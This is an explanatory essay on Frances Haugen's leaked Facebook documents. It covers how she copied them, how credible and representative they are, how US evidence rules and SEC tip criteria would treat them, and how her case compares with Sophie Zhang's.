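# Frances Haugen's Facebook documents as a precedent for judging technology whistleblowers

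## Who Frances Haugen is and what she copied

Frances Haugen is an American data scientist who worked as a product manager at Facebook from June 2019 to May 2021. Before she left, she secretly photographed about 22,000 pages of the company's internal documents. She gave them to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to Congress and to journalists, and in October 2021 she identified herself as the source on television and testified before a Senate subcommittee. The company, which renamed itself Meta later that month, said she had misrepresented it.

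Other insiders have since modelled their disclosures on Haugen's. In a public conversation with the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Jeff Horwitz, she said she felt "kind of guilty" about this because she doubted that hers was the ideal path (transcribed in Hendrix, 2022, *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect*). Anyone applying this precedent to an advanced AI company first needs to know how much it depended on her particular job and on an unusually open employer.

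A whistleblower is a person, usually an insider, who reports an organisation's wrongdoing to the authorities or the public. The SEC is the federal agency that enforces the law in US financial markets, and it has authority over Facebook because the company sells shares to the public. A non-disclosure agreement is a contract in which an employee promises not to reveal company information. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. According to Business Report's *This is how Facebook whistle-blower Frances Haugen took documents from Facebook* (2021), whistleblower law can override a non-disclosure agreement if the information bears on the alleged wrongdoing and the employee passes it on lawfully. The law protects reports to the SEC and Congress, but WGLT (2021) noted that giving the same papers to the press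 left Haugen more exposed.

The material goes by several names. The Haugen documents are everything she copied. The Facebook Files are the series of *Journal* articles that first drew on them, and the Facebook Papers are the later coverage by a wider group of news organisations, which worked from redacted copies. Writers often use either of the last two names for the documents themselves, which makes it harder to tell who saw what.

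### A product manager for misinformation

Haugen grew up in Iowa City, the daughter of two professors, and studied electrical and computer engineering at Olin College in Massachusetts as a member of its first class. According to Wunsch's (2025) review of her memoir, *The Power of One*, she then worked at Google, earned an MBA at Harvard, returned to Google, and later worked at Yelp and Pinterest. In *Protecting Kids Online* (2021), the official record of her Senate Commerce Committee hearing, she describes her field as "algorithmic products", meaning search engines and the recommendation systems that decide which posts a person sees. She therefore had specialist knowledge of much of what she later copied, but the Instagram research on teenagers, which became the best-known part of the collection, was outside her own work.

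Facebook's recruiters had been writing to Haugen several times a year. When they tried again in 2018, she answered, flippantly by her own account, that she would join only to work on misinformation, and they had such a job. Her reason was a friend who had helped her through a long recovery from serious illness and then, during 2016, drifted into online conspiracy theories, as she describes in WBUR's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's quest to make the internet safer* (2023). She did not blame Facebook in particular for that, and thought 4chan and Reddit had probably done more.

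She became lead product manager for civic misinformation on Civic Integrity, a team of about 200 people that worked on election interference and related dangers. Facebook already paid journalists to fact-check popular posts, but that programme mostly covered the United States and Western Europe. In India, Haugen said, it might check a couple of hundred stories a month. Her group's job was to find ways to limit misinformation where no fact-checker was available. Within a couple of months she had concluded she could not do it. Facebook counted a post as false only if a fact-checker had ruled on it, so her team had no accepted way to measure its success. A colleague assigned to mentor her also told her that the team should not exist.

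Haugen learned from other projects how the company distributed its staff. After the mass killings of Rohingya Muslims in Myanmar, Facebook had set up an inbox for urgent warnings from human rights groups. Haugen's team was asked to upgrade it and found it so out of date that repairs would take six months. Before the 2020 election, she told WBUR, staff charted some 60 points at which the company's products were vulnerable, marked 50 of them red, and had enough people to work on ten. These are her recollections, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, rejected the conclusion she drew from them. He wrote in October 2021 that a company that did not care about harmful content would not employ so many people to fight it.

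### The end of Civic Integrity

Facebook broke up the Civic Integrity team soon after the November 2020 election and said it had distributed the work to other units. Haugen took the decision as a sign that the leadership no longer supported the work. In her *60 Minutes* interview, transcribed in CBS News' *Whistleblower*, she said this was when she stopped trusting Facebook to invest enough "to keep Facebook from being dangerous".

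She says her contact with Horwitz began the same day. He had approached her first, and she looked up his reporting on Facebook in India before she answered. They first met in early December on a hiking trail in Oakland, according to Deccan Herald. Her new job at Facebook was in counter-espionage, and some of her colleagues were former FBI agents. Whenever she messaged Horwitz, she wondered who else was reading, and she nearly gave up several times.

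Many of Haugen's colleagues shared her worries. As she has described it, an employee who learns that a product may be getting people killed can resign, which leaves one fewer person working on the problem, or stay and burn out because the work is understaffed. Haugen decided instead to bring in the public. She told Horwitz that 10 or 20 million lives were at stake over the following 20 years, chiefly in countries abroad where Facebook is most people's route to the internet and where the company spent least on safety. The estimate is her own, and she gave no calculation for it, but it explains why she was prepared, as she said, to go to prison, and why she has insisted that the disclosures were never mainly about teenage mental health.

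Money is the other possible motive. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that set up the SEC's whistleblower programme, Haugen could receive 10 to 30 percent of any penalty the agency obtained from Facebook as a result of her complaint. However, she told the column in Deccan Herald that she was living on the proceeds of well-timed cryptocurrency purchases, and that non-profit groups paid only for travel and similar costs. Nothing in her conduct before she left Facebook suggests that the reward drove her. She had been talking since the previous December to a reporter, who could not offer her a reward.

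Haugen left Facebook when she did partly by chance. Cold weather aggravated the nerve pain left over from her illness, and she had moved to Puerto Rico during the pandemic. When she tried to make the arrangement official, she learned that Facebook did not let its staff live in a US territory. She chose to leave the company rather than return to the mainland, and had about a month before her departure.

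### Photographs of a screen

The documents were on Workplace, a version of Facebook that the company built for internal use and also sold to other businesses. It looked and worked much like the public site, with employees posting research and colleagues commenting underneath. Haugen, who was working remotely, browsed Workplace on her computer and photographed the screen with her phone, because downloads or ordinary screenshots would have been more likely to draw attention. Cameron and Wodinsky, in *Yes, There Are More Facebook Papers. Yes, It's a Lot*, confirm that most if not all of the "documents" their newsroom received were photographs of a monitor.

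A photograph of this kind records the page as a reader would have seen it, including the layout and any visible comments, but not the file's edit history or underlying data.

Haugen's access depended little on her rank. Her legal team said that most, if not all, of the documents she took were open to a large share of Facebook's employees, and that she could probably have read them from a different team. Zuckerberg had chosen to trust staff with corporate secrets, on the understanding that anyone caught leaking would be fired. Business Report lists some benefits of this policy, including comments from across the company and easier moves between teams. It contrasts Facebook with Apple, where most employees know little about projects other than their own. Google had once been about as open as Facebook but had since restricted access. Facebook was reconsidering its policy in 2021 and later restricted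 access further.

Facebook's internal systems were open to staff, but Horwitz described them as "forensically very, very precise" in tracking what employees looked at. He said he and Haugen were both baffled that no alarm went off when someone from counter-espionage opened an old slideshow that Instagram's leaders had presented to Zuckerberg. Towards the end Haugen expected to be caught every morning, and when her internet connection once dropped, she assumed the company had found her. The tracking records later helped to end her anonymity. Her lawyers told her it was "delusional" to think that Facebook would not identify her once reporters began asking for comment, and in August 2021 she made the final decision to go public.

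Haugen told CBS News that at some point in 2021 she decided to work systematically and take out "enough that no one can question that this is real". She had minored in Cold War studies, and she credited much of what scholars know about the workings of the Soviet state to an academic who copied its archives in the few years when they were open. She wanted to create a similar record that later readers could study without relying on her.

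The documents are still a selection from Facebook's internal research. Horwitz went to Puerto Rico for Haugen's last weeks at the company, and she told Cadwalladr (2026), in *'We have a $1tn company acting desperate'*, that she copied probably at least half of the material in a couple of weeks. Horwitz has said that he could not ask her to take any particular document, but he has also said "I was pushing you", and Haugen has thanked him for questions that showed her what the public would want to know. So two people with a view of the company's failings decided in a hurry which pages to open. The number of pages makes forgery harder to believe, but it does not make the collection a representative sample.

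### How many documents, and of what kind

Published figures for the size of the collection range from several hundred to 22,000, mainly because writers count different things. *Statement of Frances Haugen* (Haugen, 2021), submitted to the Senate, mentions "the documents I have provided" but gives no number. CBS News reported "tens of thousands of pages". Wunsch's review of the memoir and a second review, Australian Book Review's *The Power of One*, give the more exact figure of 22,000 pages. The host of WBUR's 2023 interview with Haugen used that figure three times, and she did not correct it. Quartz's *Frances Haugen knew it was time to blow the whistle at Facebook* gives the figure as 22,000 "documents", which is almost certainly a slip.

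Counts of documents are far lower. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues refer to more than 1,300 in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*. GIJN's *Introducing FBarchive* reports that Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab received a copy anonymously in November 2021, built a searchable archive from it, and counts more than 800 documents and roughly 20,000 images. The number of images is close to the 22,000 pages, so a "page" is most likely a single photograph, or one screenful. Spread over 1,300 documents, 22,000 photographs would average about 17 each, which is plausible for a mix of slide decks and long comment threads.

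The gap between 800 and 1,300 is harder to explain. Harvard's copy may be incomplete, or the two groups may have divided the same photographs differently, since a post with an attachment and 50 comments can count as one document or several. The best short description is about 22,000 pages in roughly a thousand documents.

They are a mixed lot. The list of titles that Cameron and colleagues published gives a good idea of the range:

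- **Research reports and slides.** Facebook's own researchers surveyed users, interviewed them or analysed their behaviour, and presented the results to colleagues. One title is "User Perspectives on Facebook's Voter and Census Disenfranchisement Policy".
- **Experiment reports.** Product teams changed the ranking of posts for some users and measured what happened, as in "Big Levers Ranking Experiment" and "What Happens If We Delete Ranked Feed?".
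- **Proposals, policy papers and launch notes.** These argue for a change or announce one. "Planned MSI Metric Changes in 2020" concerns "meaningful social interactions", a measure that Facebook used in ranking posts.
- **Staff discussions.** Employees argued on Workplace about the company's conduct, most heatedly after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

Each kind of document supports a different kind of claim. A research report is evidence of what the company's researchers had found and told others. A proposal proves that somebody wanted a change, but only a launch note or a later decision shows that Facebook made it. A comment is one employee's opinion. After the Capitol attack, one employee wrote, "We've been fueling this fire for a long time," in a post that WHYY's *The Facebook Papers* quotes. The comment is good evidence of anger among the staff but much weaker evidence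 about what caused the riot. The threads also contain some defence of the company. CBS News looked for positive remarks and found an employee who wrote that the leadership did not ignore data or dissent. A colleague replied that the writer had only joined in November 2020.

Most of the authors were researchers, engineers and other staff outside top management, but senior executives appear as well. Mike Schroepfer, then the chief technology officer, posted a message to staff on the day of the Capitol attack and drew a string of hostile replies. Haugen's lawyers blacked out the names of junior employees in the copies for Congress, which were also the copies most news organisations saw. That protected the employees, but as Cameron and Wodinsky pointed out, it also meant that reporters could not ask them what they had meant.

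### From the first story to the wider release

Haugen's lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC in September 2021, the month the *Journal* began publishing its stories. The public part of the affair then lasted six weeks.

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 September | The *Journal* publishes the first of the Facebook Files without naming its source. |
| 3 October | Haugen identifies herself on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. |
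| 5 October | She testifies before the Senate subcommittee on consumer protection. |
| 7 October | She offers redacted copies to other US news organisations on a video call. |
| 22 October | The first stories from that group appear, ahead of the agreed date. |
| 25 October | News organisations in the United States and Europe publish the Facebook Papers. |
| Late October | Facebook renames itself Meta. |

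Readers who know the story from Aaron Sorkin's film *The Social Reckoning*, released in October 2026, may remember a different order of events. Haugen told Cadwalladr that the film is "inspired by" what happened and compresses it, combining the Capitol attack with her disclosures. In fact, she still worked at Facebook during the attack in January 2021 and for four months afterwards, which allowed her to photograph her colleagues' reactions to it.

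## Why internal documents persuade more than testimony

At the Senate hearing on 5 October 2021, Senator Richard Blumenthal told Haugen that she was "armed with documents and evidence". Blumenthal, who had sued the tobacco industry as Connecticut's attorney general, compared her papers with the files that exposed how much cigarette companies had known about cancer (Rev, *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies on Children & Social Media Use*, 2021).

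The documents were persuasive partly because they were written before Haugen accused Facebook of anything. In July 2019, a month after she joined the company, a researcher there wrote "Carol's Journey to QAnon", a report on a dummy account that followed the site's suggestions. Within days, Facebook was showing the account only conspiracy theories, lies and graphic content, according to CBS News' *Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation*. The researcher could not have written the report to support Haugen's later accusations.

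The employees who wrote the documents had no part in Haugen's dispute with the company, but they had their own interests. A researcher on a safety team has some reason to stress how bad a problem is, because the researcher wants staff and wants colleagues to adopt the team's proposals. One researcher wrote in a resignation letter of August 2020 that decision-makers had "prematurely stifled" promising measures. That letter deserves about the same weight as testimony, because someone who resigns over a disagreement is already a party to it.

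Much of the material also reflected badly on Facebook, even though its own employees wrote it. One researcher estimated that the company caught less than 1 percent of the hate speech posted by users in Afghanistan. Employees rarely gain by making up a figure like that on a forum their managers read.

The documents were also specific enough for Facebook to check. In April 2020 a researcher told colleagues that Zuckerberg did not want to go ahead with parts of a plan for reducing bad content in the News Feed "if there was material tradeoff" with engagement, meaning how much people click, comment and share. Facebook could look up the meeting, question the researcher and publish the rest of the exchange. It could not do this with a former employee's general complaint that the company put growth first. A false denial would also have been risky, because so many employees could have read the same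 pages.

### Authenticity, representativeness and truth

A reader of a leaked document has to judge separately whether it is genuine, whether it gives a fair picture of the whole, and whether its author was right.

Facebook mostly objected that the documents were a "curated selection" that misrepresented its work, an objection that makes sense only if the documents are genuine. Senator Marsha Blackburn said the company had released two of the studies itself the week before the hearing.

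Haugen could not show that her selection was representative. When Senator Ted Cruz asked her about the Instagram research, she answered, "I only know what I read in the documents". She added that Facebook had not released all of its research, so she did not know what the rest contained.

Brian Boland, a former executive who had spent more than a decade at Facebook, partly corroborated the documents. He read some of them for CBS News and said they matched his own experience, which he had gained in a different position and without relying on Haugen. But he had resigned because he feared that Facebook was polarising society, so he was likely to agree with what he read.

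How much each test matters depends on the accusation. If the accusation is that Facebook's researchers warned of a problem, one genuine page containing the warning proves it, even if many other pages are reassuring. To judge whether Facebook habitually ignored such warnings, the reader needs to know about the ones it heeded. If the accusation is that the product harmed people, the researchers' methods have to be sound.

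### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. In its odds form it reads:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, correspond to a probability of 20 percent. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

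Suppose a former employee publicly claims that a company's managers knew a feature was harming users and decided to keep it. As an illustration, take a reader who had thought there was a 20 percent chance that this was true. The reader thinks the employee would be three times as likely to make the accusation if it were true as if it were false. The odds that it is true therefore rise from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of 43 percent.

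Next, the minutes of the managers' meeting on that feature come out, and the company confirms they are genuine. The reader judges that such minutes would look damning 80 percent of the time if the claim were true and 4 percent of the time if it were false. Damning minutes are therefore 20 times as likely if the claim is true, which raises the odds that it is true to 15 to 1, a probability of 94 percent.

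But suppose the source searched for damaging pages and found this one. Every large company produces some pages that look worse than the facts behind them, such as a careless summary or a draft that nobody adopted. If one document in 5,000 gives this particular false impression, a source who searches 1,000 documents has about an 18 percent chance of finding at least one. The reader might therefore raise the 4 percent to 20, which lowers the ratio to 4 and the probability to 75 percent.

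| Evidence (illustrative numbers) | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| Testimony alone | 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Testimony and a confirmed document | 3 × 20 | 15 | 94% |
| Testimony and the same document, picked by the source | 3 × 4 | 3 | 75% |
| The picked document without the testimony | 4 | 1 | 50% |

The last row is there because multiplying the ratios is valid only when the testimony and the document are independent evidence. Haugen knew the Instagram research only from the documents, so her testimony about it added very little to them, and counting both means counting the same evidence twice.

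The company's confirmation that the documents are genuine makes them much stronger evidence. Without it, a reader who allowed a 10 percent chance that a source with no damning minutes would forge some would have to lower the ratio from 20 to about 6.

A source can reduce doubts about selective disclosure by releasing more of the collection, or by producing similar findings from teams that worked separately. The company can also settle whether the selection was misleading by publishing what the source left out. Cruz complained that a Facebook witness had told the committee the week before that the Instagram findings needed context, but had then declined to provide any. Such a refusal counts only somewhat against a company, because it may have privacy or legal reasons for withholding research.

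### Company records in court

American courts also separate the question of whether a document is genuine from whether its contents are true. Under Rule 901 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, the side offering a document needs only enough evidence to support a finding that it is what that side claims. The person who photographed a screen can testify that they took the photograph. A judge may also consider the document's appearance, contents and internal patterns, or accept a certificate from the company's record keeper.

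Photographing documents on a screen does not seriously limit their use in court, because Rule 1003 treats a duplicate like the original unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or admitting the copy would be unfair. If the opposing side controls the original, knows that it will be at issue and fails to produce it, the court can accept other evidence of what it contained. Ordinarily, though, a witness may not recite a document from memory to prove what it said, because Rule 1002 requires the document itself. Haugen's recollection of the slides alone would therefore have been much less useful in court.

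The documents must also get past the rule against hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts normally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement. However, Rule 801(d)(2) does not count an opposing party's own statements as hearsay, including those its employees made about matters within their jobs while they still worked there. A Facebook researcher's report on her own study fits this description, but Haugen made her accusations after leaving, so a court would normally have to hear them from her in person.

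The condition about job duties excludes much office talk. The treatise chapter *§ 32.09 Agent Admissions* gives the example of a truck driver, whose account of his own accident can be used against his employer but whose views on an SEC investigation cannot. By the same reasoning, an engineer's comment about the causes of the Capitol riot would be much harder to use against Facebook than a ranking team's report on its own experiment.

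A statement can meet all these conditions and still be wrong. In *Mahlandt v. Wild Canid Survival Research Center*, an employee stated that a wolf had bitten a child, although he had no personal knowledge of it. According to LexPlug's account of the case, the court held that his statement was still admissible against his employer. The jury had to decide whether to believe it.

The rule also does not require the statement to have hurt the company when the employee made it. A separate exception covers statements against interest, but it applies only when the author is unavailable to testify. The statement must also be against the author's own interest, and a researcher who reports bad news about Facebook is not usually exposing herself to a lawsuit.

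Rule 803(6) makes an exception to the hearsay rule for business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record at or near the time of the event, and the business must have regularly made and kept such records. The other side can still defeat the exception by showing that the source or circumstances look untrustworthy. Routine measurements of how much hate speech a system removes would probably qualify, but a farewell post or an angry comment thread probably would not.

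An amendment to Rule 801 makes the rules of evidence more favorable to testimony. Under a U.S. Supreme Court order (2026), it takes effect on 1 December 2026. The amended rule allows a witness's earlier inconsistent statement to count as proof of what it asserts even if the witness did not make it under oath. If a former employee tells a reporter one thing and a jury another, the statement to the reporter could then count as evidence. The amendment does not change the rule on an opposing party's statements.

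### What the SEC asks of a tip

The SEC officials who sort tips use looser criteria than the rules of evidence that bind courts. They are generally more likely to forward a tip to enforcement staff if it is specific, credible and timely, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). A tip has a better chance if it names the people involved, gives examples of fraudulent transactions or points to non-public materials that show the fraud. To qualify for a reward, the whistleblower must declare under penalty of perjury that the information is true. Giving the same information to a newspaper does not count as giving it to the SEC.

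A whistleblower who doesn't have the relevant documents can still tell the SEC where to find them. The agency's form asks for a description of all supporting materials in the whistleblower's possession and the location of any others, according to Zuckerman Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program*. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who identified key witnesses and documents in an existing investigation and helped staff prepare subpoenas. An insider who knows exactly what to ask for can therefore be useful even with very few documents. Good leads also help a tip stand out among the many the agency receives, which numbered about 27,000 in fiscal year 2025, including some 12,000 from two people.

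Haugen's complaints needed internal documents more than most complaints do. Hendrix (2021) reported in *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC* that they alleged "material misrepresentations and omissions" in what Facebook told investors. A misstatement is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor. Facebook's statements were public, but to show that the company knew they were false or misleading, Haugen had to compare them with its own research.

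### Research on evidence and effectiveness

There is little research on how much more often a report succeeds when documents accompany it, and the better-known studies examine what makes employees speak up. In *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, Miceli and Near (1985) analysed questionnaires from nearly 8,600 randomly selected employees of 15 organisations. Employees who had observed apparent wrongdoing were more likely to report it if they had convincing evidence or if the wrongdoing was serious. A later study by Miceli's team, which the British Psychological Society summarised, reached a similar conclusion, and the researchers suggested that employers could teach staff what counts as sufficient evidence.

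Neither result shows that evidence makes a report succeed, but they suggest why the effect would be hard to measure. If people with good evidence are more likely to come forward, many of the weakest cases never become reports. Documents may also be easier to find where the wrongdoing is large, so well-documented reports might succeed more often for that reason alone. A fair test would compare reports of similar seriousness with and without documents. The SEC probably has the data, since it asks about supporting material on its form, but in its annual report it breaks tips down only by type of violation and country of origin.

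### Sophie Zhang

Without such a study, the nearest comparison is with another Facebook whistleblower, Sophie Zhang. She worked at the company as a data scientist for nearly three years, on a team that looked for fake engagement. She found politicians using fake accounts to manipulate the public in their own countries, and she raised it with everyone up to a vice president. In 2020 Facebook fired her for poor performance and told her that she had spent more time on her investigations than on her formal duties. *Facebook whistleblower* (Ortutay, 2021) reports that as she left she posted a 7,800-word memo on the internal forum, which BuzzFeed was the first to publish. A year later, The Conversationalist (2021) described Haugen as an international media star and Zhang as virtually unknown.

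Zhang, like Haugen, had documents to support her account. CJR's *A tale of two Facebook leaks* (2021) recounts that she gave a large set to Julia Carrie Wong of *The Guardian*, who published a series of articles from April 2021. One showed how the president of Honduras had inflated his popularity with thousands of fake accounts, and another how Azerbaijan's ruling party used Facebook to harass journalists. The series drew some attention, but far less than Haugen's disclosures did. Zhang was arguably the better witness, since she had done the investigations herself.

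There is fairly good evidence that subject matter explains part of the difference. One of the *Journal*'s articles from the Haugen documents dealt with human trafficking and violence abroad. It had the same source, newspaper and kind of evidence as the article on teenage girls and Instagram, but as Wong pointed out to CJR, it was not the story that got the congressional hearing. Senators of both parties could easily take up the mental health of American teenagers.

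Timing also helped Haugen. In August 2021, Blumenthal and Blackburn wrote to Zuckerberg to ask how Instagram protected children, and they thought he evaded the question. The *Journal*'s stories the following month gave Congress information it had already requested.

Haugen was also better prepared for publicity. She had a former aide to Barack Obama as her publicist, lawyers from the non-profit Whistleblower Aid, and a release planned in stages, while Zhang said she had "zero PR preparation and did everything myself". CJR adds that Haugen is white and at ease in the spotlight, while Zhang is a transgender woman, the daughter of Chinese immigrants, and an introvert. It may also have been easier to write Zhang off as a disgruntled former employee because she had been fired, whereas Haugen had resigned.

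Two cases cannot settle how much each of these factors mattered, but they show that documents alone are not enough to win public attention. Most readers never came across Zhang's evidence, and nothing in the coverage suggests that those who did thought it was false.

### What the documents supported in Haugen's testimony

In her written statement to the Senate, Haugen said the documents "prove" that Facebook repeatedly misled the public. In several of her main claims, she cited a finding or decision that someone at Facebook had written down and supplied the reason herself.

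| Claim at the hearing | Material in the documents, as she described it | What she inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg rejected safety changes in April 2020 | Notes of briefings at which staff gave him the options | Staff bonuses may explain why |
| Facebook misled advertisers about hate speech | An estimate that it caught 3 to 5 percent, and talking points for sales staff | The talking points were untrue |
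| Facebook neglects users who do not speak English | Spending on misinformation by language, about 87 percent of it on English | The company spends most where it earns most |
| Facebook considered hiding "likes" for the sake of appearances | Research that found little benefit, and advice to launch anyway | Almost nothing, because staff wrote the reason down |
| Facebook relaxed its safeguards after the 2020 election | None that she cited in her answer | It wanted its growth back |
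| Facebook consistently puts profit before safety | A number of individual decisions | The decisions amount to a general pattern |

The best-documented claim about Zuckerberg himself concerns a decision he made in April 2020. Staff had offered him what they called soft interventions, which slow the spread of posts without deleting any. One was to drop "downstream MSI", a part of the ranking system that favoured posts likely to set off further comments and shares. Haugen told the senators that he would not accept the change if it had "any impact" on the company's main engagement measure. In the researcher's memo that CBS News quoted, the condition was a "material tradeoff", which makes the refusal narrower. Haugen also acknowledged that Facebook later switched off downstream MSI for health and civic content, though she said its systems were bad at recognising such content.

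Haugen and Horwitz had read the minutes together and could not understand the decision. Their best theory was that employees' bonuses depended on the engagement measure. When the motive first came up, Haugen stressed that this was "just our interpretation". Later in the hearing, Blumenthal raised the bonuses as something she had told the committee. She corrected the name of the measure but did not repeat the caveat, so a viewer who tuned in late would have heard the theory presented as a finding.

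The claim about advertisers depends on how one interprets what the sales staff told them. According to Rev's transcript, Haugen quoted the staff as saying, "We take down all the hate speech when we find it". That statement could be literally true even if the company found only 5 percent of the hate speech. The documents make a strong case that advertisers would have gotten the wrong impression, but they do not show that anyone intended to deceive them.

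Project Daisy, the plan to hide likes on Instagram, is an exception because the documents dealt with motive directly. By Haugen's account, staff advised Zuckerberg to go ahead even though hiding likes did not work, because governments, journalists and academics wanted it. An outsider could have suspected this but had no way to prove it.

Haugen's broadest claim, that Facebook consistently chose profit, is the hardest to support with the documents she selected. She softened it under questioning. She said she did not think Facebook had ever set out to build a destructive platform, and she told Senator Rick Scott that its people had done the best they could within their incentives.

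On a few points Haugen could speak from her own experience, without documents. She said that her counter-espionage team could handle only a third of the cases it knew about. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether Facebook's explanation for breaking up Civic Integrity was just an excuse, she replied, "I cannot see into the hearts of other men". She told him instead that everyone in her own group of seven, most of whom had come from Civic Integrity, had left it within the same six weeks for other jobs at Facebook or elsewhere.

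## How the documents reached the SEC, Congress and the press

Haugen went to a newspaper before she went to the authorities. When other news organisations reported on her documents in October 2021, they usually explained that she had disclosed them to the SEC and that her lawyers had given redacted copies to Congress. That was true of the copies they had received, but it left out her contact with Horwitz, which began in December 2020, nine months before her lawyers filed the SEC complaints in September 2021. She left Facebook in May 2021 expecting the *Journal* to start publishing within about six weeks, as she reminded him in the conversation that Hendrix transcribed, but it took four months.

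AIWI's *Frances Haugen*, a case study by an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, gives a different order, in which she contacted a lawyer first. Horwitz's recollection is better evidence because he was there, and he placed the legal preparation after her last weeks at Facebook. The order matters to anyone who wants to follow her example because, as far as the public accounts show, she was working with a reporter but had not filed a complaint during the months when she was copying documents, so she lacked the protection that a complaint brings.

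### Legal help

Haugen chose Jeff Horwitz partly because he was less sensationalist than the alternatives. "I auditioned Jeff for a while," she said in Deccan Herald's *Inside the big Facebook leak*, a reprint of Ben Smith's *New York Times* column. Horwitz could not represent her or tell her that she would be all right. Many people told her that she would go to jail, citing Edward Snowden, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, who had all leaked government secrets. Horwitz thought the comparison made no sense, since she had no security clearance.

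Her lawyers came from Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit that John Napier Tye founded in 2017. Tye had worked at the State Department, and in 2014 had reported concerns about National Security Agency surveillance through official channels, which cost him about $13,000 in legal fees. His organisation had mostly represented government employees. In The Markup's *The Making of a Modern Whistleblower* (2021), he recalled that Haugen called him on the encrypted app Signal at the suggestion of a mutual colleague, and that he advised her to file with the SEC. She hesitated because she did not want to make an enemy of Facebook. Tye replied that filing would give her legal protection from retaliation under Dodd-Frank and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which was passed earlier, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. He also thought the SEC was one of the agencies most likely to act against the company.

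The protection had gaps. Both laws cover retaliation connected to employment, such as firing or demotion, and Haugen had already left Facebook. Tye said courts had read some other federal statutes to cover retaliation after a job ends, and he expected them to read these two the same way. His case was stronger for her reports to the SEC and Congress, because federal law bars employers from blocking such communications, and he said Haugen's confidentiality agreement with Facebook acknowledged this. None of that covered what she had given to the *Journal*. Tye had told CBS News that Dodd-Frank protected her from lawsuits, but he admitted to The Markup that even a frivolous claim could be "very costly and devastating". Facebook did not sue her.

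By early October 2021, Whistleblower Aid had spent well over $250,000 on legal fees, security, media coaches, travel, computer hardware and a team to redact the documents for the case. It had to spend most of this before it could tell donors that there was a Facebook whistleblower.

Haugen was later ambivalent about the help. She told Horwitz that Whistleblower Aid was vital for national security whistleblowers but not necessarily a good fit for her, and that she had not known how to compare lawyers. She wanted someone to publish a simple guide to the strengths of different whistleblower law firms. She had no media training until five days before she recorded her *60 Minutes* interview.

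### What the SEC complaints alleged

CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* counted "at least eight" complaints in October 2021, and Just Security's *SEC Complaints Fallout from the Facebook Files* summarised all eight. In each, Haugen's lawyers compared what Facebook had told investors or the public with what its own staff had written.

| Subject | Facebook's public position | Internal material that the lawyers cited |
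|---|---|---|
| Teenagers' health | Zuckerberg did not believe the platform harmed children | Research in which some teenage girls said Instagram made their problems worse |
| The 2020 election and the Capitol attack | Facebook removed language that incited violence | It acted on as little as 1 percent of violent speech |
| Ethnic violence abroad | It was taking the right steps after Myanmar | It lacked software to detect rule-breaking posts in Hindi and Bengali |
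| Prominent accounts | The same rules applied to everyone | Staff reviewed less than 10 percent of the content covered by a special programme |
| "Meaningful social interactions" | The 2018 ranking change favoured friends and family | The change made outrage and misinformation more likely to spread |
| Human trafficking | Facebook had policies and technology to prevent it | Traffickers used its products to recruit and exploit people |
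| Number of users | Audience figures for advertisers | The figures counted some people with several accounts more than once |
| Hate speech | It removed over 90 percent of what it identified | It removed 3 to 5 percent of all hate speech |

The complaint about prominent accounts is the simplest example of the method. Facebook had said publicly that it removed content that broke its rules "regardless of who posted it". But an internal programme called XCheck, pronounced "cross-check", shielded nearly a million accounts, pages and other entities from much of the normal enforcement. The lawyers quoted an admission in an internal report on XCheck that the company was "not enforcing our policies and standards" for a small group of users. Facebook answered that XCheck added a step so that the company could enforce its rules accurately on difficult content. That may have been the purpose, but it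 does not reconcile Facebook's public statement with the internal report.

A public statement that contradicts a company's internal research breaks securities law only if it is false or misleading and material to investors. The case is stronger if the company already had the research when it made the statement, so the dates of both are important. In the complaint about teenagers, Haugen's lawyers gave three reasons why the truth would have mattered to investors: families might leave the platforms, which would reduce advertising revenue; some investors would refuse on ethical grounds to own the shares; and others would fear tougher regulation.

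All three reasons depend on a chain of later events. The complaint about user numbers is more directly linked to money, because Facebook earned nearly all its revenue from advertising and sold some ads by the number of people reached. One internal report estimated that properly counting people with several accounts would shrink the audience of most broadly targeted campaigns of one type by 5 to 8 percent. This complaint is the most conventional securities case of the eight, though it received little of the publicity.

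The hate speech complaint is harder to judge because it relies on two figures that measure different things. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower's power*, which carried the *Washington Post*'s reporting, Zuckerberg told Congress that Facebook removed 94 percent of the hate speech it found. Facebook's own researchers estimated that it removed less than 5 percent of all hate speech on the site. Suppose users post 1,000 hateful messages, and Facebook finds 50 of them and removes 47. It has removed 94 percent of what it found and 4.7 percent of the total, so both statements are true. The lawyers therefore could not point to a direct contradiction and had to make the weaker, though reasonable, argument that the 94 percent figure would mislead investors into assuming that most of the hate speech was gone.

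Outsiders could not test these comparisons properly in October 2021 because, as Just Security pointed out, they could read the complaints but not the underlying documents. The SEC had the documents and the power to investigate, but it could decide whether to do so and how long to take. It would not tell CBS News whether an investigation existed.

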